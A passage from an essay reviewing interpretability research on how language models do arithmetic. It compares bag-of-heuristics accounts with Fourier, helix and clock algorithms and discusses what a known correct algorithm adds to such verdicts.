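The team compiled a list of rule types from these maps. It includes ranges, remainders, digit patterns (such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place), and pairs of equal starting numbers. In division, a neuron may also favour two to four unrelated answers. Some neurons raise the logits of the answers that fit their rule. Others respond to only one of the starting numbers, and later layers seem to use their output.

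An automatic procedure then compared every important neuron with every rule. Take the rule "the answer ends in 4" for addition:

1. List all the prompts whose answer ends in 4, and call their number *k*.
2. For every prompt, multiply the neuron's activation by the amount its output vector adds to the logit of the correct answer. This is the neuron's contribution.
3. Take the *k* prompts with the largest contributions.
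4. Calculate what share of them are on the first list. If the share is at least 0.6, the neuron matches the rule.

The procedure uses only the activation for rules about a starting number. A neuron can match several rules, and 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one.

The team chose the threshold of 0.6 by inspecting matches by hand, because nobody knows independently which rules the neurons follow. How strict the threshold is depends on the rule. An unrelated neuron would score around 0.1 on the rule "the answer ends in 4", since about a tenth of answers do, but around 0.5 on "the answer is even", which is not far below the threshold. The list of rules is also long, with 83 remainder rules alone for each number in the problem. The 91 per cent figure therefore shows that most of these neurons resemble some rule on the list, but it doesn't measure how well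 the rules describe them.

### Removing the rules

Two ablation experiments tested whether the rules affect the model's accuracy. In the first, the team set all the neurons that matched one rule to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on 100 prompts to which the rule applied, and by less on 100 prompts to which it didn't. The team says the drop was not larger because some neurons fail to respond to prompts that fit their rule, and because several other rules support each answer.

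In the second experiment, the team listed the rules that fit each problem's numbers and answer, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules for that problem. In all four models, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to rules that didn't fit. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment provided, because the researchers predicted which neurons the model would need from the numbers in the problem alone.

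The team also examined Llama3-8B's mistakes. On numbers up to 300, the model gets 97 per cent of additions and 84 per cent of multiplications right. When the team compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones, the wrong ones had more matching neurons, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit. So the rules applied but raised that logit too little, which counts against the explanation that too few rules covered the difficult problems.

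Finally, the team looked at copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, from step 23,000 to the end at step 143,000. The neurons took on their final roles gradually. At each intermediate stage, the neurons that already had their final roles accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Removing the 25 best-matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The team found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism, unlike in the grokking networks, which memorized first. However, even the fully trained Pythia gets only 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right on this range of numbers, so its history may not be much help in understanding how a model becomes good at arithmetic.

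Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they could only look for rules that people recognize. They could not identify a pattern in the unclassified 9 per cent of neurons, but those neurons might also follow rules. The same limitation affects the neurons they did classify, because a neuron that fits a familiar description may be part of a less familiar mechanism.

### Slow waves and fast waves

Four months earlier, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had described addition in terms of waves in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older 48-layer model, on additions of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7 per cent of unseen problems right. They then converted each layer's output into logits and split the logits into waves across the possible answers.

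Their example is 15 + 93 = 108. A slow wave, which repeats only after hundreds of numbers, favours all answers near 108. A wave that repeats every 2 numbers favours even answers, and waves with periods of 5 and 10 favour answers with the right last digit. The slow waves don't need to peak exactly at 108, since the fast waves separate it from its neighbours. The sum of the five largest waves was already highest at 108.

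To test whether the model depends on these waves, the team removed either the fast ones, with periods of about 10 or less, or the slow ones. Accuracy on the test problems was as follows.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's errors also fit this account. Without slow waves in the MLPs, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without fast waves in attention, they were off by less than 6.

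Pre-training on ordinary text seems to supply the fast waves. The vectors that represent numbers in pre-trained GPT-2-XL already contain strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition from scratch, it developed no fast waves and reached only 94.4 per cent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2-small reached 54 per cent from scratch, but 100 per cent when it started with the pre-trained model's number vectors and random weights everywhere else.

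Nikankin and colleagues object that this model had been fine-tuned on addition, and they call the Fourier account "only a partial view" of a mechanism with many other kinds of rule. The first objection has limited force, because Zhou and colleagues also found the fast waves in GPT-J and Phi-2 without fine-tuning, when the prompt included four solved examples. In those tests, 93 per cent of GPT-J's wrong answers and 73 per cent of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because a model could use waves and other rules at the same time.

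### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and argued that models add with the clock algorithm. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as Nikankin and colleagues had, and Llama3.1-8B. They proposed that each model represents a number *a* as a combination of nine values,

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

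The first value places the number on a line, and each of the four pairs places it on a circle. The number 36, for example, is 36 hundredths of the way round the largest circle, six tenths of the way round the circle for last digits, and at the start of the circle for odd and even. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and the paper also calls the version with four circles a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers gave it a prompt with the wrong first number, patched in a fitted helix for the right one, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. The helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with up to 8.34 when they patched in the model's real representation. A standard statistical summary with nine values, as many as the helix has, raised it by up to 6.13, and a polynomial by only 3.09.

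In GPT-J, the computation appears to run in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert this into logits. To study individual neurons, the researchers kept the 4,587 most important ones, about 1 per cent, and replaced all others with their average values. GPT-J still got 80 per cent of the prompts right. They then replaced the input to each of the kept neurons with a formula made of straight lines and waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. With these formulas, the model performed about 75 per cent as well as with the real values. So waves explain most of what these neurons do, but other patterns could account for the rest.

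Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. That step distinguishes the clock algorithm, which multiplies cosines and sines, from the pizza algorithm, which starts from a midpoint. Their results are therefore good evidence that the models add with waves, but not that they use the clock algorithm. They acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods, and the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

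The two papers also tested different domains. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers from 0 to 99 with instructions in the prompt, and GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 without instructions, and GPT-J got 23 per cent of additions right. A mechanism that mostly works on the smaller domain may fail on most of the larger one, so both papers could be right about GPT-J.

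### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit. The last digit narrows the answer to 85, 95, 105 and so on, and any estimate less than 5 away from 95 picks out the right one. Zhou and colleagues found that slow and fast waves divide the work in the same way. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1, which is not what the researchers saw inside it.

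Anthropic describes a mix of approximate and precise strategies and uses neither label. A reader's review of the company's full paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, calls the model's method learned heuristics. The review's example is a feature (a pattern of activity that the researchers' tools pick out) that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. That feature works like one entry in a table of last digits. The model's accuracy depends more on whether it has the rest of the table than on what we call that entry. Anthropic notes that its research method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

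### Six months after August

The most detailed evidence for a general mechanism comes from questions that aren't phrased as sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. Earlier work had shown that the model's vectors for the months lie on a circle, so a natural way to answer would be to start at August and move six twelfths of the way round, as the small networks do in modular addition.

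The model's mistakes suggest that it doesn't add months on a circle, where four months after November would be no harder to find than four months after January. The model was right every time when the answer fell within the same year, but its accuracy fell to 55 per cent when it had to continue past December. It also does badly when asked directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24.

Feucht and colleagues concluded that the model adds 6 to 8 (August is the eighth month) to get 14, then converts 14 to February. To find where this happens, they used a trained search for the directions in the model's internal state that carry the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number to add without disturbing the other. Just after it, they mostly couldn't, and the answer had appeared. The same happened with weekdays,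 hours and, less cleanly, ordinary addition. The circle of months was not detectable at the last position until layers 22 to 25, too late to have produced the answer.

They then copied the relevant part of the state from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Patches like this between tasks gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching.

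In the other direction, they copied from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition, and the model tended to answer 14. This worked in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The patch never made the model answer with a month. When the correct month was September, the patched model answered 9 for some questions and 21 for others. If the model had been adding on a circle of twelve months, 9 and 21 would have been the same point.

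The method also worked on questions the model had got wrong. The model gives the wrong month when asked which month comes twenty months after October, the tenth month. But patching its internal state from that question into an addition prompt can produce 30, the correct sum of 20 and 10. Across the wrongly answered questions about months, the correct sum appeared in 63 per cent of interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, an error that could easily be mistaken for a failure of addition if only the final answers were examined.

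### Twenty-eight neurons

The team next looked for the neurons in layer 18 that do the adding. They measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies along the directions that carry the sum, and chose a cut-off by eye. This left 28 neurons, 0.2 per cent of the layer. These 28 include all the neurons that months and weekdays depend on, and all but one of those for hours.

Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting every other neuron in the layer to zero left it at 86 per cent. The rest of the network ran normally in both cases, so the second result shows that addition needs few other neurons in this layer, not that the 28 can add by themselves. Most of the new mistakes involved large numbers, and the team suspects that the cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods. When the task was to add up to twelve months to a month,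 accuracy was 81 per cent with the layer intact, 37 per cent without the 28 neurons, and 78 per cent with only those neurons left in the layer.

Each neuron's activation rises and falls regularly as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Its output vector points into the plane that represents the circle of the same period, and the vectors of neurons with the same period add together. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, and the total for the period-5 group points approximately to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The period-10 and period-20 groups also point to 2, and the period-2 group points to 0. These periods suit a base-ten number system, and none matches the number of days in a week, months in a year or hours in a day.

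The study also provides some evidence about the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in this model computes two values from its input and multiplies them. For hours, 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add, which gives the kind of product that the clock requires. But in ordinary addition, all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both values, so this evidence doesn't show how the model solves "6 + 8 =".

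The account has some inconsistencies and gaps. For weekdays, one experiment worked only if Monday counted as 5, and another worked best with Saturday as 0. Setting the waves to a chosen sum steered the model's answers on average, but this required making the waves ten times their normal size, and it failed on some questions. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts 14 to February, and they don't assume that other models work the same way.

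### A heuristic, or one term of an algorithm?

Two of the 28 neurons respond to parity, one when an even number is added to an odd number and the other when both numbers are even. Setting both neurons to zero moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. Nikankin and colleagues' matching procedure would probably label these neurons as remainder rules, but Feucht and colleagues call them the period-2 part of an addition mechanism.

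For whole numbers, these descriptions are the same. A wave of period 2 is cos(π*n*), which equals 1 for every even number and −1 for every odd one, so a neuron that follows this wave exactly also follows the parity rule exactly. Taken alone, the neuron is a heuristic, because it favours half of all possible answers and doesn't distinguish among them. But the same is true of each wave in the Fourier algorithm, and that doesn't show that the small networks lacked an algorithm.

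With longer periods, a rule and a wave make different predictions. Under a rule, a neuron for answers ending in 4 should respond to 14, 24 and 34 but not to 33 or 35. A wave of period 10 that peaks at 4 still has 81 per cent of its full height at 33 and 35. The matching procedure gives both a perfect score of 1, however, because it checks only the *k* prompts with the largest contributions, and in both cases those are prompts whose answers end in 4.

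The ablations don't distinguish separate rules from an algorithm made of waves either. If a model spreads a wave over several neurons that peak at different digits, removing the neurons that peak at 4 will mostly damage answers ending in 4. Nikankin and colleagues found this pattern and took it as support for separate rules. Their experiments are good evidence against a stored table of answers and show that the neurons matter where the rules imply they should. They did not test the rules against an algorithm made of waves.

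Some of the published examples look more like waves than rules. One addition neuron in the last layer of Llama3-8B is labelled "6 in the tens place" and "ends in 64". The ten numbers whose logits it raises most all end in 63 or 64, including 164, 163, 464, 363 and 63. A rule about the tens digit would favour 61 and 68 just as much, whereas a wave of period 100 that peaks between 63 and 64 would produce this list. Other examples don't fit waves well. The ten numbers that a subtraction neuron labelled "multiple of 8" favours most, including 192, 384 and 288, are all multiples of 16, and none of the periods in the helix would produce that pattern. Another neuron responds when the two numbers being subtracted are equal, and it promotes 0. These neurons support the view that waves are only part of the mechanism.

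The neurons' position in the network also matters. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) applied the same matching procedure to Llama-3-8B and two smaller models, using sums written in symbols, in Python code and as word problems. For addition in symbols, almost four fifths of the labels concerned the result and about a fifth the numbers being added. A neuron that responds to the result may be calculating a property of it, or it may be reading a sum that earlier layers have already produced. In this study, a probe could read the answer more than half the time from layer 19 onwards, which fits the calculation that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the heuristic neurons in later layers may therefore be turning a finished sum into an output token. Nikankin and colleagues treated all 16 layers as one unordered bag,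 which would hide a sequence of calculation followed by output.

The labels are also less stable than the neurons' effects. Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of failures in addition and subtraction. But only 54 per cent of the shared addition neurons received exactly the same labels in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31 per cent. The labels overlapped well above chance, which the team takes as evidence that the neurons keep their roles, but the partial match also suggests that the labels capture those roles only roughly.

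Researchers have classed the same kind of evidence as both algorithmic and heuristic. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of multi-digit addition in LLaMA-3-8B, classes the helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark as algorithmic and the Fourier features of Zhou and colleagues as heuristic, although both earlier papers describe numbers as combinations of waves with nearly the same periods.

Kantamneni and Tegmark mention the bag of heuristics in one sentence and don't try to refute it. Feucht and colleagues cite it as earlier work on arithmetic neurons without discussing its conclusion. Comparing their results directly with those of Nikankin and colleagues would be difficult because the two studies used different versions of Llama and selected neurons differently. Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons in 16 layers by their effect on the answer, while Feucht and colleagues searched one layer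 for neurons that write to the directions carrying the sum. The first method collects every neuron that helps the model choose the right answer, including those that only sharpen the output, while the second is designed to find the parts of a shared calculation.

For addition, then, the evidence doesn't establish that these models have no algorithm. An intermediate sum used for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers is hard to explain as a set of separate rules that each make certain answers more likely. But this doesn't show that the models add exactly. Llama3-8B still makes mistakes with numbers below 300, and nobody in this debate has derived its answers from the waves for every pair of inputs, as He and colleagues did for their small network. For multiplication and division, there is less of an alternative to the heuristic description. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tried the helix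 on multiplying by 1.5 and on whole-number division, it did worse than the standard statistical summary with the same number of values.

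## What does a known correct algorithm add to the verdict?

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic without an algorithm by comparing the models with two things. The first was the column method that children learn at school, which is a reference algorithm. The second was the set of right answers, which come from the reference function. Llama3-8B gets some problems wrong, and the team contrasts this with the robustness of "a genuine algorithmic approach". The two comparisons support the conclusion in different ways.

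Researchers can use the reference function to count the errors a network or a proposed rule makes. A reference algorithm also gives them intermediate values to look for inside the network. For example, column subtraction on 226 − 68 has to produce an 8 for the ones column and some record of the borrowed ten, so a researcher can look for a part of the network that is active exactly when a problem needs borrowing. The clock algorithm instead computes the cosine and sine of the summed angle, and Nanda and colleagues found both in their small network.

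Knowing several correct algorithms lets researchers compare them as rival explanations, as with the clock and pizza algorithms. A perfect score can't distinguish between them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that behaviour can still help distinguish them if researchers study unusual cases and patterns of breakdown, because different algorithms fail in different ways. For example, a faulty column method that always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger would answer 242 to 226 − 68. A mechanism that combines a rough size with an exact last digit would be more likely to answer 148 or 168.

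The argument for heuristics usually combines four observations: parts of the network follow rough rules, none of these rules matches the reference function, the network makes mistakes, and researchers find no sign of a known algorithm. They conclude that the network has no general algorithm, but it could have one even if all four observations are correct.

### A definition that depends on the right answer

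Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, give a formal definition of a heuristic. Their task is to say which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two numbers and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the sizes of their units in metres, the correct rule *g* looks at the sign of

log *r*₁ − log *r*₂ + log *s*₁ − log *s*₂.

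The first quantity is larger when this sum is positive, and the second when it is negative. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using logarithms to base 10, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units −2, for a total of −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

A comparison rule *f* is a heuristic if it disagrees with *g* on at least one pair of quantities:

there exist *q*₁ and *q*₂ such that *f*(*q*₁, *q*₂) ≠ *g*(*q*₁, *q*₂).

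"Choose the larger number" is a heuristic because it wrongly picks 110 cm. "Choose the larger unit" gets this pair right, but it is also a heuristic because it wrongly picks 2 m over 300 cm. Under this definition, a rule that fails once in a million comparisons is as much a heuristic as one that fails half the time.

Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron a heuristic because of the prompts that activate it and the answers it promotes. Sasaki and colleagues note that their own definition differs because it comes from the structure of the task and doesn't depend on any particular model. Researchers can therefore use it to classify a rule before examining a network, but not to show that a network uses that rule. The neuron-based definition applies only to parts that a network does use, but it would also count a neuron as a heuristic if that neuron contributed one term of an exact calculation.

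Sasaki and colleagues also say that exact and heuristic computation may coexist in the same model. Their experiments favour the heuristic account of how models compare quantities, but they don't claim to have ruled out exact computation.

### Rough rules can be exact together

The correct rule for comparing two lengths adds the difference between their numbers and the difference between their units, with equal weight. A rule that uses only one of these differences is a heuristic. Finding both differences inside a model therefore doesn't show whether it compares lengths exactly, because it may weight them unequally.

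The answer depends on how the model weighs the cues and how precisely it records them. If it gave the unit difference only 90 per cent of its proper weight, the total for 110 cm and 1.2 m would be 1.96 − 1.80 = 0.16, and the model would wrongly choose 110 cm. If it recorded only which number and which unit was larger, the two cues would cancel out and it would have no basis for choosing. Sasaki and colleagues argue for heuristics partly because coarse versions of the cues predict the models' preferences better than the precise differences do.

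The same thing happens with the rules for subtraction. The answer to 226 − 68 is even and leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5. Five different last digits are even, and a number that leaves remainder 3 can end in 3 or 8. Only 8 satisfies both rules. This works for every whole number:

| Remainder when divided by 5 | Last digit if even | Last digit if odd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
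| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 |

The two rules together always identify the last digit, though neither does alone. Larger divisors can identify the whole answer. For example, eight numbers below 1,000 leave remainder 33 when divided by 125 (33, 158, 283, 408, 533, 658, 783 and 908). Each leaves a different remainder when divided by 8, and only 158 leaves 6. This is the Chinese remainder theorem again, which McCracken and colleagues used to explain modular addition.

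Nikankin and colleagues write that in arithmetic "no heuristic is likely to generalize to all possible results". That is true of each rule alone, but it doesn't follow for a set of rules. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* calls this mistake the heuristic exclusion fallacy: concluding that a performance has no reliable basis because it depends partly on a simple heuristic that would be unreliable alone. The paper grants that this reasoning often works for people. If a pupil adds whenever a word problem contains "more" and subtracts whenever it contains "less", the teacher has good reason to doubt that the pupil understands it. But in a network, other pathways may supply what the heuristic lacks, as when Claude combines a rough estimate of 36 + 59 with an exact last digit.

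Still, a network can have a set of rules that would be exact together and make mistakes because it applies them too weakly. Suppose the parity rule and the remainder rule each add one point to the digits they allow. The correct digit, 8, gets two points, while 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 get one, so 8 wins as long as the rest of the network changes that gap by less than one point. Nikankin and colleagues found slightly weaker total support for the correct answer on problems that Llama3-8B got wrong. This fits both a set of rules that is too rough and an exact set applied too weakly.

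### Right up to 1,000 and wrong beyond it

Nikankin and colleagues used only problems in which both numbers and the answer were single tokens, which for Llama3-8B means whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. A restriction like this can decide whether a mechanism counts as a heuristic. For example, every number from 0 to 999 has a unique pair of remainders when divided by 8 and by 125. Suppose a network finds these two remainders for the answer and outputs the smallest number that has them. It would answer 158 to both 226 − 68 and 1,226 − 68, because 1,158 has the same remainders as 158. The same rules therefore match the reference function if the domain stops at 999, but are a heuristic if it goes further.

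Every physical device has some limit of this kind. A calculator with an eight-digit display can't show a nine-digit sum, but that doesn't mean it adds by heuristics, because the same procedure would work for longer numbers if the machine had more room. So it would be unreasonable to require a network to be right about all numbers. But if researchers choose the domain after seeing where the network fails, they can reach either verdict.

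In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue that longer numbers are a fair test of addition because extra digits make the problem bigger without changing the rule. A model that has learned the rule should keep working, or get gradually worse as it runs into limits of memory or precision. The models they tested were nearly perfect on lengths seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. They also examined six remedies from earlier work. Many extended the range, some by a lot, but none removed the sudden drop.

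These results show that the models don't compute addition over the larger domain, but they are weaker evidence about the mechanism inside the smaller one. Barman and colleagues note that in earlier studies, success with longer numbers depended strongly on how a model represents digit positions. A network with an exact procedure for adding columns would show the same sudden drop if it had never learned to find the ninth digit.

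### Plus and quus

This difficulty is older than neural networks. Barman and colleagues take it from Saul Kripke, a philosopher who in 1982 published an interpretation of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone now asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, quus:

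*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as plus, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer to 68 plus 57, and not 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but questions whether anything in your past shows that you meant plus. Wittgenstein's version, which *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes, is that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any course of action can be made to fit one.

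One reply is that you were disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. Barman and colleagues object that the sceptic can then ask how you know that your disposition was for plus and not for quus. Kripke's answer was that a way of continuing is correct if it survives correction by a community of speakers. Barman and colleagues think this helps less with models, because speakers are continually corrected by others, while a model at test time is only compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. *Machines of Meaning* also appeals to norms, but holds that the norms come from meaning and not the other way round.

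Researchers studying a network that does arithmetic can avoid part of the problem by choosing addition as the reference function, which makes 125 the right answer by stipulation. But they still don't know which function the network computes. When Llama3-8B occasionally gets a sum wrong, its answers fit equally well whether we say it adds but sometimes malfunctions, or that it flawlessly computes another function that differs from addition on those inputs.

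Looking inside the network can help researchers tell whether it computes addition or quus. A network that computed quus would need some part that responds when a number reaches 57, and researchers can search for that part and ablate it. This wouldn't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who could ask what the same parts would do on inputs that nobody has tried. But it gives researchers evidence beyond the network's answers, and it lets them ask whether an error comes from the adding mechanism or from something that interferes with it.

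### When a correct mechanism loses

Errors can hide a correct mechanism. The grokking networks had one before their test accuracy rose, a sequence that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also emphasizes. Errors also hid a correct mechanism in the questions about months that Feucht and colleagues studied.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested more extreme conditions. They trained two-layer networks to add modulo 113 on half of all possible pairs, and in the hardest case they replaced 80 per cent of the training answers with random wrong ones. A network that fits this data has to memorize thousands of false answers, and its performance on unseen questions suffers. They then found the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and kept only that frequency in both its input and output weights. The filtered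 networks answered nearly all unseen questions correctly, while the discarded parts mostly kept the ability to reproduce the false answers.

This is more convincing than Swaroop's similar experiment because Liu and Lu kept the strength that each neuron had learned at its main frequency, as well as its phase. The two input phases also added up to the output phase, as the known solution requires. However, the filter worked so well because the team already knew that addition on a circle should produce waves. They also tried to separate the general part of the network from the memorized part with a method that needed no knowledge of the task. This improved accuracy on unseen questions, but much less than the filter did. The difference gives some idea of how much a known algorithm helps a researcher.

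Researchers can also find a reliable mechanism when they know only the right answers. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to close the brackets in short lines of code. A line containing "str(str(" might need two, three or four closing brackets depending on what came before it, and the models could produce any number from one to four as a single token. All the GPT-2 models failed every problem that needed four. The researchers then tested whether each attention head and neuron, on its own, gave the right token a higher logit than the other three.

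The researchers called a part's mechanism sound only if it was at least 70 per cent accurate for more than one number of brackets. Otherwise, a part that always promoted four brackets would have looked perfect on every problem that needed four. In CodeLlama-7b, a model trained on code, a single attention head was almost always right and outperformed the whole model, which averaged 96 per cent. They then increased the contribution of the most reliable parts by up to a factor of two. This raised some models' accuracy on the bracket task from 0 to about 100 per cent without harming their general ability to write code, and it improved one model's arithmetic by up to 20 per cent.

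Rai and colleagues conclude that models fail because faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones. This explanation fits CodeLlama-7b well, but their standard for "sound" is much lower than exactness. In GPT-2 Small, only one attention head and no neurons met that standard, and the head met it for only two of the four bracket counts. Boosting several partly reliable components is a useful repair, but it doesn't show that the model already had a general mechanism for counting brackets.

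A correct mechanism can also fail because it receives the wrong information. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* describes a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained in 2024 to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. Nearly all of its turns were legal, but some implied streets that could not exist, and it did badly when the researchers forced it to take detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it was far from having learned the street map. In 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas recovered an accurate map from the network's internal values. They traced the errors to the part that tracks the taxi's position, which becomes too weak on detours and unusually long trips.

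Errors still matter in these cases. Someone who asks the taxi network for directions still gets an impossible route, and a network in which other mechanisms usually override the correct one is not performing a general computation over the whole domain. If researchers explained every error as interference, nothing could count against the claim that a network has an algorithm. Liu and Lu's explanation is credible because they extracted the correct mechanism and showed that it works on its own.

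### Looking for the wrong algorithm

A failed search for column subtraction shows only that a network doesn't use column subtraction. Similarly, if Feucht and colleagues had stopped after finding no addition on a circle of twelve months, Llama-3.1-8B would have seemed to have no general method for questions about months.

Even for modular addition, researchers kept finding new possible algorithms. While some teams were finding alternatives to the clock algorithm in trained networks, theorists worked out a solution for networks with one hidden layer. It uses every available frequency, so anyone who identified the algorithm by a small number of frequencies would have missed it. According to McCracken and colleagues, the idea that networks converge on similar solutions seemed untenable by this stage.

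A network can also have more than one mechanism for the same task. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* calls a second mistaken inference the localisation fallacy. Researchers find a reliable circuit, notice that it is inactive on some other inputs, and conclude that the network has no reliable mechanism for those inputs. The paper cites a study in which Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could perform a task without the rest of the network, penalizing each search for reusing connections. They found several circuits with little overlap, and no connection was indispensable.

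Finding an algorithm is therefore usually stronger evidence than failing to find one. There is strong evidence for an algorithm if a network contains the predicted intermediate values and changing them changes the answer as predicted. A failed search counts against general computation only to the extent that researchers have tried most of the plausible algorithms, and they rarely know how many there are. Williams and colleagues add that there is seldom only one correct way to divide a complex system into parts, so the best description depends partly on whether researchers want to predict, explain or control the network.

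### Are heuristics all there is?

Some people in interpretability go further and suggest that every network is a bag of heuristics. On this view, each layer applies many simple functions that it learned from the training data, later layers use the results, and nothing else happens. This fits the many simple rules that researchers have found. It also helps explain backup heads, since we would expect a network that learns many similar rules to have spares. Researchers could also put the view into practice by studying the rules one at a time.

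The main objection is that this description excludes nothing, because with a large enough bag, any computation can be divided into simple steps, including those everyone calls algorithms. For example, a computer adds two binary digits with two logic gates. An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of the digits is 1, which gives the last digit of the sum. An AND gate outputs 1 if both are 1, which gives the carry. XOR alone gives the right answer for 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 but gives 0 instead of 2 for 1 + 1, so it is a heuristic by the definition of Sasaki and colleagues. AND alone is right only for 0 + 0, so it is a heuristic too. Together they are right in all four cases, and a chain of such gates adds numbers of any length the machine has room for.

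Defenders of the view accept that chained heuristics can do what looks like reasoning. They say its real prediction is that people will be able to understand the individual heuristics. But people understand logic gates, and that does little to help them understand a computer made of billions of gates. To make a prediction that could fail, the view would need limits, for example on how many earlier heuristics each one can depend on, or how many a person must consider at once to explain an answer.

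An adder differs from a pile of gates in how the gates are connected. The second column needs the carry from the first, so the gates can't work independently. Nikankin and colleagues also make a claim about connections, one more specific than the general view. They describe the mechanism as an "unordered combination" of heuristics whose separate contributions add up. This could turn out to be false, and the neurons that seem to supply information to later layers already involve some order. To find out how much the order matters, researchers would have to trace what each neuron receives from earlier ones, which can't be learned by matching neurons to rules one at a time.

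## What is missing when the task is open-ended language?

A researcher who studies how a model answers "226 - 68 =" knows the one right output, can state the domain (whole numbers from 0 to 300, say), and knows procedures that give the answer. A researcher who studies how a model summarizes a report has none of these three things in full. Many different summaries would be good, nobody can list all the reports that people might want summarized, and good writers don't follow an agreed procedure. Other tasks have only some of the three.

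### Three things that come apart

Modular polynomials have right answers and a stated domain, but often there is no known algorithm that a network might be using to compute them. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on formulas such as *a*² + *ab* + *b*² modulo 97. For *a* = 10 and *b* = 7, the formula gives 100 + 70 + 49 = 219, which leaves remainder 25 when divided by 97. Anyone can calculate this by hand, but the steps don't explain how a one-layer network could do it. The team could derive exact algorithms for only a few of the formulas.

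Trained on 30 per cent of all pairs, the networks learned *a*² + *b*² and (*a* + *b*)², and their weights contained waves like those in networks that add or multiply. For *a*² + *ab* + *b*², they needed 80 per cent of the pairs, and the team found no clear pattern. That result is hard to interpret, because networks that multiply also looked messy until researchers put the numbers in a different order.

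*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) approaches the problem from the other side, by writing down a network's weights by hand. One small network per term does the multiplying, by adding exponents, and another network adds up the terms. With enough neurons, this works for any modular polynomial, including some that trained networks fail to learn. The paper proposes that ordinary training succeeds when the formula has the form

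*h*(*g*₁(*a*) + *g*₂(*b*)),

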